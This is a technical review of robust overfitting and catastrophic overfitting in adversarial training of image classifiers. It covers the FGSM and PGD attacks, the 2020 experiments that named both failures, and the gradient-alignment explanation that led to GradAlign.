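# Theories of robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training

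## Adversarial training and the two ways it fails

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. An ordinary classifier can classify most new photographs correctly but get most of them wrong after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. Adversarial training counters this by attacking the network in this way throughout training and teaching it the right label for each altered image.

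Adversarial training works, but it tends to fail in two ways. In robust overfitting, resistance to attack on new images slowly declines while resistance on the training images keeps improving. In catastrophic overfitting, which occurs when training uses a one-step attack to save compute, the network abruptly loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks. Researchers named both failures in 2020 and have proposed many explanations and even more remedies.

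### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show an image of a pig that a network labels an airliner after faint noise is added.

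The perturbation budget, ε, sets how small the changes must be. Under the usual convention, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them in absolute size. A common budget is 8/255. Digital images store each color channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker shift each number by up to 8. The permitted images form a box around the original, and at its corners every value has changed by the full ε. A network that withstands every change inside the box may still fail on a slight rotation of the image, which changes many pixel values by more than ε.

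Researchers report a network's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, so testing against a weak one gives an optimistic estimate of how safe the network is.

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. Nothing in that goal mentions an attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker into the goal itself:

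min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. For each input, the inner maximization finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the program attacks the images with the weights held fixed, then adjusts the weights by a small gradient step with the attacked images held fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this alternation when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact worst-case δ. The gradient of the loss at that δ is then also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, because their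 loss has kinks and the attacks are approximate, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found that the worst-case training loss still goes down steadily.

### FGSM, PGD and what they cost

Finding the exact worst-case change is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so no known fast method always succeeds. Adversarial training therefore uses approximations, two of which are standard.

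The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. It discards the sizes of these rates and keeps only their signs. Then it moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

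δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point in the box, moves every value by a step α smaller than ε, and clips back any value that has left the box. It then repeats with a fresh gradient at the new point. The number in a name such as PGD-10 is the number of steps. For the CIFAR-10 dataset of small color images, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. To check whether PGD was missing much worse points, they restarted it from 100,000 random places around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is good evidence that gradient-based search rarely finds points much worse than those PGD finds, though it cannot rule out an isolated one.

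PGD training is slow. An attack with N steps needs N gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly N + 1 times as long as usual. FGSM needs only one extra computation, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about as long as two ordinary epochs. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) measured about 25 seconds per epoch for FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 105 for seven-step PGD, which is close to the two-to-eight ratio of their gradient computations. People accept the risks of one-step training because it is about four times faster.

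### When one step is enough

For a linear classifier, FGSM is no approximation at all. Let f(x) = w·x, where w is a list of weights, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of f(x). The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. After an attack the margin becomes

y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

The attacker wants to minimize y times the bracketed sum. Each term involves only one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. With |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the minimum of y wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, at δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ). The worst change is therefore δ = −yε·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM gives the same δ because the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative number times y w, so its sign is −y·sign(w).

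Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and y = +1. The margin is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the prediction is correct. With ε = 0.2, the worst change is (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2), which moves the input to (0.1, 0.4, 0.2). The new margin is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the prediction is now wrong. The margin falls by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. Most other changes of the same size do less damage, and (+0.2, +0.2, −0.2) raises the margin by 0.1.

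With three inputs, the budget had to be large to do harm. An image has thousands of inputs, and ‖w‖₁ grows with their number while ε stays fixed, so many tiny changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised the error to 99%.

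The linear case also removes the inner maximization, because it can be solved exactly. For logistic regression, adversarial training amounts to minimizing the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x)). (The version Goodfellow and colleagues print has a sign error for y = −1.) Because FGSM already finds the worst case in a linear model, no stronger attack exists and catastrophic overfitting cannot occur. Linear models are therefore the easiest to solve but don't help explain catastrophic overfitting.

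Deep networks are not linear, and FGSM uses the gradient at only one point, the original image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that one step is guaranteed to find the maximum if the gradient is constant throughout the box, a condition called local linearity. Suppose instead that the loss at distance t along FGSM's chosen direction is 1 + 4t − 5t², and the budget is t = 1. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM takes the full step, and the loss falls from 1 to 0. The maximum along this direction is 1.8, at t = 0.4, where an attack with smaller steps would find it. Such failures also occur in real training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls training inputs whose loss falls under the attack "abnormal adversarial examples" and reports that a few of them appear before catastrophic overfitting sets in.

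### The two failures

Of the two failures, robust overfitting looks more familiar. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and gave the standard example. A network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 reached a robust test error of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). By the end of training, its robust test error had risen to 51.4%, although its robust training error had kept falling. The attack was PGD throughout, so the failure was in generalizing from training images to new ones.

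Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on new data during training. It differs from the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on new data. The gap can widen while both accuracies rise, if training accuracy rises faster, so a theory that explains a large or growing gap does not by itself explain robust overfitting.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network suddenly becomes much more accurate against the attack used in training while losing its robustness to stronger attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a network during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saw its accuracy against PGD drop from 40.1% to 0.0% as its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. More recently, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints every 25 batches in a similar run and found that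 the collapse took 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse.

The word "overfitting" is misleading here because the network overfits to the attack used in training, not to the training images, which are no safer than new ones. Wong and colleagues defined the failure by a sudden fall to 0% in PGD accuracy on the training data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines it more generally as a sudden rise in accuracy against the weaker attack used in training and a sudden fall in accuracy against a stronger attack, on both training and test data. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also observed it with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so it is not limited to FGSM. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, describes the failure as more common in single-step training, which leaves open the possibility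 that it also occurs in other kinds of training.

| | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gradual, over many epochs | Sudden, within an epoch or a few |
| Usual trigger | Long training, often after a cut in the learning rate | A one-step training attack, especially with a large budget or step size |
| Robust accuracy on training data | Keeps rising | Collapses under PGD, jumps under the training attack |
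| What reveals it | The same attack, on new data | A stronger attack, on any data |

The last row gives a practical test. If PGD starts to break the network on its own training images, the problem is catastrophic overfitting. If the network still resists PGD on training images but its robust accuracy on held-out images falls, the problem is robust overfitting. The PGD attack must be strong enough to reveal the collapse. After the collapse in Pan's run, measured robust accuracy was still 86% under a three-step PGD attack with small steps, while the ten-step attack broke the model.

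One-step training can suffer either failure. When Rice and colleagues reduced the FGSM step size to 7/255, they avoided catastrophic overfitting but still saw robust overfitting. They took this as a sign that robust overfitting is related to how adversarial training generalizes, regardless of attack strength.

### What would count as an explanation

To explain either failure, a theory needs a stated model (a type of network, a distribution of data, an attack and a training rule), stated assumptions, and a derivation of the training curve people observe. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for the whole field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They want theories that start from a first-principles description of training, make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check, and are explicit about where they stop applying. They accept interim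 assumptions, provided that somebody eventually explains those too.

A theory of either failure has to explain specific features of the training curves. In the CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues, error on clean test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, while robust error rose by eight points, so a theory in which the network simply gets worse at everything is wrong. For catastrophic overfitting, the derivation has to produce a sudden drop in robust accuracy, the simultaneous jump in FGSM accuracy, and the dependence on the size of the perturbation budget.

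Much of the literature offers correlations and remedies, which fall short of explaining why overfitting happens. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that local linearity drops sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurs. This is an important clue, but it remains a correlation until someone derives the loss of linearity from the training rule, and it could even be the same event measured in another way. Remedies are even weaker evidence of a cause. Early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training, recovers most of the robust accuracy lost to robust overfitting, but it would do so whatever the cause.

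Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe how a method's success can make a poor explanation of it seem credible. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, made training easier. Its inventors attributed this to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", but never defined the term precisely enough to test the explanation. Others repeated it as established fact, and later work suggested that it may be wrong.

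Lipton and Steinhardt also warn about theorems that do not support a paper's main claim. In this field, the risk lies mostly with upper bounds. An upper bound on robust error on new data can grow during training whether or not the error itself rises, so proving that the bound grows does not show that robust overfitting occurs.

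## 2020: the experiments that named the two failures

Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University named these failures in two papers released within weeks of each other in early 2020. They came across catastrophic overfitting first, while trying to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training.

### Reviving one-step training

By 2020, most researchers had given up on FGSM training because multi-step attacks could fool the networks it produced. One alternative that needed less computation than PGD training was "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues had introduced in 2019. It goes over each batch of images several times in a row, and each time it uses a single gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. Every update to the perturbation is a full-size FGSM step, yet the resulting networks withstood PGD attacks.

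Wong and colleagues looked for the difference. Free training carries the perturbation left over from one batch into the next, as a starting point. A perturbation computed for other images is unlikely to suit the new ones, so they guessed that it helped only because it was not zero. Their version of FGSM draws a starting point η at random, with each value uniform between −ε and ε, and takes one step of size α from there:

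δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

The clipping is the same as in PGD.

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had already tried starting from a random corner of a box half the size and taking half a step. When Wong and colleagues repeated that recipe ten times on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy averaged 35% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have worked while others failed almost completely. A uniform start and a full step gave 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

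The main experiments trained PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. To save more time, Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a speed-training competition: low-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate that rises from zero to a peak and then returns to zero. All the runs below used both techniques.

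| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
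| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The results supported the guess about free training, since a leftover perturbation worked nearly as well as a random one. The paper's larger claim, that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training, is harder to accept. It is consistent with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but they used a different network and a weaker test attack. In the table's like-for-like comparison, PGD training scored 4.6 points higher than the best FGSM run but took more than five times as long.

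FGSM training could reach 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs and about six minutes, while the original PGD code took roughly 83 hours on the same hardware. But PGD training with the two borrowed techniques reached 45% in 17 minutes. Most of the speedup came from the learning-rate schedule, the lower-precision arithmetic and the change of network, and the one-step attack made training only about three times faster.

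On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, FGSM training took 12 hours on four graphics cards, while free training took 52. At a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 43.4% with FGSM training and 43.3% with free training. At 4/255, it was 30.2% and 31.1%. This was an easy test of the random start, because FGSM training on ImageNet does not collapse at either budget even without one, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion later found.

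### The collapse and a cheap check for it

Two rows of the table end at 0.00%. One is plain FGSM, and the other adds a random start but uses a step of 16/255, twice the budget ε. Each coordinate of the random start lies between −ε and ε, so adding or subtracting 2ε always moves it to the edge of the box or beyond, and clipping sets it to exactly ε or −ε. The perturbation therefore always ends in a corner of the box, as it does in plain FGSM.

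Wong and colleagues tried step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy improved as the step size increased to 10/255 but was zero above 11/255, so the best step size was very close to those that failed completely.

In a failing run that Wong and colleagues plotted, robustness collapsed within a couple of epochs. They suggested that earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed for the same reason. Clean accuracy did not reveal the collapse. It was 85.18% for the collapsed network, trained with a zero start, and 85.32% for the healthy one, trained with a random start. PGD tended to find perturbations well inside the allowed box when attacking collapsed networks, but at its edges when attacking healthy ones. Wong and colleagues inferred that the collapsed network had learned to resist only perturbations at the corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected this explanation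 a few months later.

The collapse is visible on training data, so a small check can catch it. At the end of each epoch, the program attacks one batch of training images with five-step PGD. If accuracy on that batch has suddenly dropped, the program stops training and keeps the earlier weights. With this check, plain FGSM ended at 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero, and the run with the 16/255 step ended at 40.38%.

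Stopping this early lowered clean accuracy, though, to about 71% in the two rescued runs, some 14 points below the others. The run with a zero start had stopped about two thirds of the way through, while the learning rate was still high, which probably explains much of the drop. The drop in robustness also grows with the perturbation budget. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% robust accuracy from random-start FGSM with early stopping and 30.65% from ten-step PGD training.

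The random start did not remove the problem either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10 it raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy was zero again by 10/255. They also saw free training and a two-step version of PGD training collapse at larger budgets, so the failure is not confined to one-step attacks. Training length also matters. When Rice and colleagues ran random-start FGSM for 200 epochs at a budget of 8/255, the recommended step size of 10/255 eventually led to collapse.

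### Robust overfitting across datasets

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks to study robust overfitting. They usually trained for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They tested with the same kind of attack. Besides the usual limit on the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞), they tried a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length (ℓ2). The datasets were SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they continued training networks that other researchers had released.

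The table gives test errors in percent. "Best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust error, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
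| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

Robust error rose in every case. It also rose in an ℓ2 run on ImageNet, from 63.0% to 94.8%, although the paper gives conflicting values for that run's budget. Clean error mostly held steady or fell slightly. The exceptions are CIFAR-100 under the ℓ2 budget and, above all, ImageNet, where clean error rose by more than 13 points. The ImageNet curves are by far the noisiest, with a standard deviation of almost nine points in robust error over the last five epochs.

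Comparing the luckiest checkpoint with an average would produce some gap from noise alone. To check this, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a checkpoint of a smaller network than the one in the table. Its robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint in hindsight, so luck explains very little of the gap on CIFAR-10.

The lowest error on CIFAR-10 came right after the first cut in the learning rate, so the cut itself could have caused the overfitting that followed. Rice and colleagues replaced it with schedules that lowered the rate gradually, either in small steps, linearly or along a cosine curve. The error curves became smoother but still turned upward, and none of these schedules produced a checkpoint as good as the best one from the abrupt cut. With a cyclic schedule, the best checkpoint came near the end of training,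 but stretching that schedule over 300 epochs made the results worse.

Robust overfitting does not require an abrupt cut in the learning rate either. On SVHN, where training began at a rate of 0.01, it set in before any cut. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, later kept the rate at 0.01 throughout training and still saw robust test accuracy decline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe reaches the same rate after its first cut. Perhaps overfitting depends on the rate being low, and the sudden drop only makes the turning point easier to see.

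### Early stopping and the other remedies

Early stopping changed how researchers had to interpret earlier progress. The leading method was TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. It trains on clean images and adds a penalty for how much an attack changes the network's predictions. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES until training converged, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The 43.4% result depended on stopping soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

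They then applied early stopping to ordinary PGD training as well. With the same network and 20-step test attack, its best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES figure. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms. They compared it directly only with TRADES, but the conclusion was reasonable because TRADES had the best existing results.

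Rice and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for ordinary overfitting. The table shows robust test error on CIFAR-10, in percent, with each remedy at its best setting.

| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, using held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4 | 55.2 (51.4 in the paper's appendix) |
| Cutout (hiding a random patch of each image) | 46.7 | 48.8 |
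| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra images labeled by another network | 40.2 | 47.1 |

No remedy used alone gave better results at the end of training than early stopping did. Weak penalties left the overfitting in place, while strong ones removed it but restricted the network so much that it performed equally badly on training and test images.

Extra data, combined with early stopping, gave the only clear improvement on early stopping alone. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier. Robust error then stayed roughly level instead of climbing, but it varied by almost ten percentage points from one epoch to another. It was 40.2% at a well-chosen epoch but averaged 47.1% at the end of training, so the gain was unreliable without a checkpoint chosen on held-out images. More data still seems to address something that penalties on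 the weights do not.

Early stopping is still standard advice. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) examines Muon, a newer rule for turning gradients into weight updates. Muon made faster progress early in training, but in several runs the last checkpoint was much less robust than the best one. The paper recommends using robust accuracy on held-out data to decide when to stop.

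### Why the result was a surprise

In ordinary training, by contrast, large networks can fit every training image and still do well on new ones, and their test loss usually keeps improving for as long as training continues. Practitioners had therefore learned to train large networks for a long time. Many routinely saved the best checkpoint, but it tended to be one of the last.

Earlier work had hinted that adversarial training was different. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021), Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network could reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training images and do far worse on new ones. That is a large robust generalization gap, but not robust overfitting. In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues briefly noted that longer training could hurt robustness under an ℓ2 budget. Rice and colleagues then showed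 that longer adversarial training normally hurts robustness.

To test whether the networks overfit because they were too large, Rice and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer network. Across the whole range of widths, the error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Doubling the width from the usual setting lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final one from 51.4% to 48.8%, but the wider network's error still rose seven points between its best checkpoint and the end of training. Extra width and extra training both make it easier to fit the training images, but the extra width lowered error on new images and the extra training raised it. A theory that treats the two as interchangeable forms of "complexity" will therefore get one of these results wrong.

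### What a theory has to reproduce

Later experiments found that robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget grows. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0 to 10/255 and tested each against its own budget. They found no robust overfitting at small budgets and a great deal at large ones. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, saw the same trend between 2/255 and 8/255, but described the effect at 2/255 as milder, not absent. Xiao and colleagues, using a fixed learning rate, also found a faster decline at larger budgets. The trend is well supported, but it is unclear whether robust overfitting disappears below some budget.

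For robust overfitting, the facts to explain are these:

- Robust accuracy on new data rises, peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.
- Clean accuracy usually survives the fall and may improve slightly, although on ImageNet it dropped.
- The fall is larger at larger ε.
- It appears under many learning-rate schedules, including a low fixed rate.
- Wider networks are more robust at their best and at the end of training, but they still decline.

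For catastrophic overfitting:

- The collapse is sudden. In a recent run by Pan, PGD accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, and across three runs the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.
- FGSM accuracy jumps as PGD accuracy falls. Clean accuracy can rise too, and in Pan's measurements it went from 73% to 80% within 100 batches.
- The collapse depends on ε and on the step size, and a small increase in either can turn a successful run into a failure.
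- Longer training can bring it on at settings that are safe in a short run.

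## 2020–2022: catastrophic overfitting as a loss of local linearity

Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion gave the first mathematical account of catastrophic overfitting a few months after Wong and colleagues named it. Their account is based on local linearity, the condition under which FGSM is exact. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear inside the perturbation box, so FGSM works. If the loss later becomes strongly curved, FGSM produces the wrong perturbation, and training on it does not remove the curvature.

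### What happens when the loss bends

Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 4t(1 − t), where t runs from 0 at the original image to 1 at the edge of the box. FGSM takes the full step to t = 1, where the loss is 0, and misses the maximum of 1 at t = 1/2.

The weight update uses only the loss at t = 1, which is already zero, so there is nothing to correct. If the curve grows tenfold, to 40t(1 − t), the worst loss rises from 1 to 10 while the loss at t = 1 stays at 0.

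Now suppose that the loss is initially the straight line 4t, so FGSM correctly finds the highest loss, 4, at t = 1. Training can reduce the loss there to 0 by flattening the line, which makes the network robust in this direction. It can also bend the line into 4t(1 − t), which still has a peak at t = 1/2. Both changes reduce the training loss by the same amount, so the FGSM objective does not rule out the bend. Whether training produces it depends on how gradient descent changes the weights, which this example does not show.

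To track the curvature in real networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as

E [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

where η is a random point in the box, cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and E averages over images and over η. Alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way everywhere in the box and close to 0 if gradients at different points are nearly at right angles.

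When PGD accuracy collapsed in the CIFAR-10 run, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. At the same time, FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been almost as good an attack as PGD while needing less computation. The timing supports the account but doesn't show which change caused the others.

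### Random starts and the length of the perturbation

The account also had to explain why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had blamed the collapse on training only at the corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner before the weight update. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners is harmless if a multi-step attack chooses the corner.

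Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli later reached the same conclusion with a different experiment. In one-step training, they started each attack from a random corner of the perturbation box and used a step size that limited each pixel's change to four possible values. The best robust accuracy was 42.7%, the same as when the starting points were drawn from the whole box.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Plain FGSM changes each of the d pixel values by exactly ε, so the perturbation's Euclidean length is ε√d. After a random start, some pixel values end up less than ε away from where they began. For a start drawn uniformly from the box and a step size α between 0 and 2ε, their lemma gives

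E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The proof treats each pixel value separately. The change to a pixel value starts out uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. If the gradient is positive, the step shifts this range to between α − ε and α + ε, and clipping then reduces anything above ε to ε. The average square of the result is the expression under the second root, and a negative gradient gives the same value. Summing over all d pixel values and taking the root gives the bound, because the average length is at most the root of the average squared length.

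The bound is √(2/3)·ε√d, or about 0.82ε√d, when α = ε. It rises to about 0.89ε√d at α = 1.25ε, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended. At α = 2ε, it reaches ε√d, the length of a plain FGSM perturbation, and training with a random start had collapsed at this step size.

The proof assumes that the random start remains uniformly distributed once the sign of the gradient is known. This holds if the gradient is the same throughout the box, but can fail if the loss is curved. Suppose the loss is lowest at the original image in every pixel value. The gradient at the random start then always points away from the original, so with α = ε every pixel ends up changed by the full ε. Clipping still keeps the perturbation's length from exceeding ε√d, but the formula is reliable only while the network is close to linear.

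Shorter perturbations should help because the error of a linear approximation grows with distance. For a smooth loss, the error is roughly ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so halving the perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter. This argument does not carry over directly to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks are piecewise linear in their inputs, so their slope changes only at the boundaries between pieces. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the error for perturbations with every entry at ε or −ε, then set growing fractions of the entries to zero, which shortened the perturbations without changing the largest entry. Over 512 test images, the error depended strongly on length, and it was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for those with random signs.

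If perturbation length is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should work as well as a random start. At ε = 8/255, the recommended random start gives a length of about 7/255 times √d. With early stopping, plain FGSM reached 45.35% robust accuracy with a step of 7/255 and 36.35% with the full step, compared with 45.60% for the random start. Long training requires a shorter step. In 200-epoch runs by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, plain FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting with a step of 5/255 but not with one of 6/255.

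### Why FGSM works at first

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's second lemma concerns untrained networks. It uses a convolutional network with a single layer, which compares small filters with patches of the image:

f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ max(wᵢ·zⱼ + bᵢ, 0) + c

Here zⱼ is the j-th of k patches that do not overlap, wᵢ is the i-th of m filters, bᵢ and c are constants, and uᵢⱼ is the weight on the response of filter i to patch j. The lemma assumes that:

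- each patch has at least two pixel values, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1;
- the filters and output weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, and the constants bᵢ are zero;
- the numbers of patches and filters both go to infinity.

Gradient alignment is then at least

max{ 1 − √2 · ( E exp(−(w·z/‖w‖₂)²/ε²) )^½ , 0.5 }

The direction of this network's gradient depends on the image only through which units are on, so noise changes it only by switching units on or off. To switch off a unit, the noise must lower the unit's input by more than its current value. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this happens at most half the time, which gives the 0.5 however large the budget is. When ε is small compared with the patch, switching is rare and the bound approaches 1.

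This explains why FGSM training succeeds at first. The lemma covers one layer and random patches, but ResNet-18, a deeper network, behaved similarly, starting at an alignment of 0.85. The result applies only before training, because the weights are no longer independent after the first update. The proof doesn't limit how far or how fast alignment can fall after that.

### Collapse from a single filter

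To see what destroys alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a single-layer network with only four 3×3 filters on CIFAR-10. With FGSM training at ε = 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6, in the same way as the deep network. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require a deep network or a huge number of weights.

One of the four filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares a pixel with its neighbors and strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. That filter and its outgoing weights grew much larger than the others. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

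A network with a single filter shows how this works. Its gradient alignment for an image is

(sum of uⱼ² over patches on both before and after the noise) / √( (sum of uⱼ² over patches on before) × (sum of uⱼ² over patches on after) )

On a clean image, the Laplace filter's units were mostly off, with inputs just below zero. A little noise turned nearly half of them on. Suppose 100 patches have equal weights, 2 are on before the noise, and 50 are on afterwards, including those 2. The alignment is then 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2, so a barely visible change to the image turns the gradient by almost 80 degrees.

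This experiment comes closer to showing a mechanism than the paper's other evidence, because removing one component restored most of the lost linearity. It does not explain why FGSM training produced a Laplace filter, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

Their remedy, GradAlign, therefore acts on the whole network. It adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

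λ · E [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, so shrinking the gradients does not reduce it. Minimizing it requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with plain FGSM.

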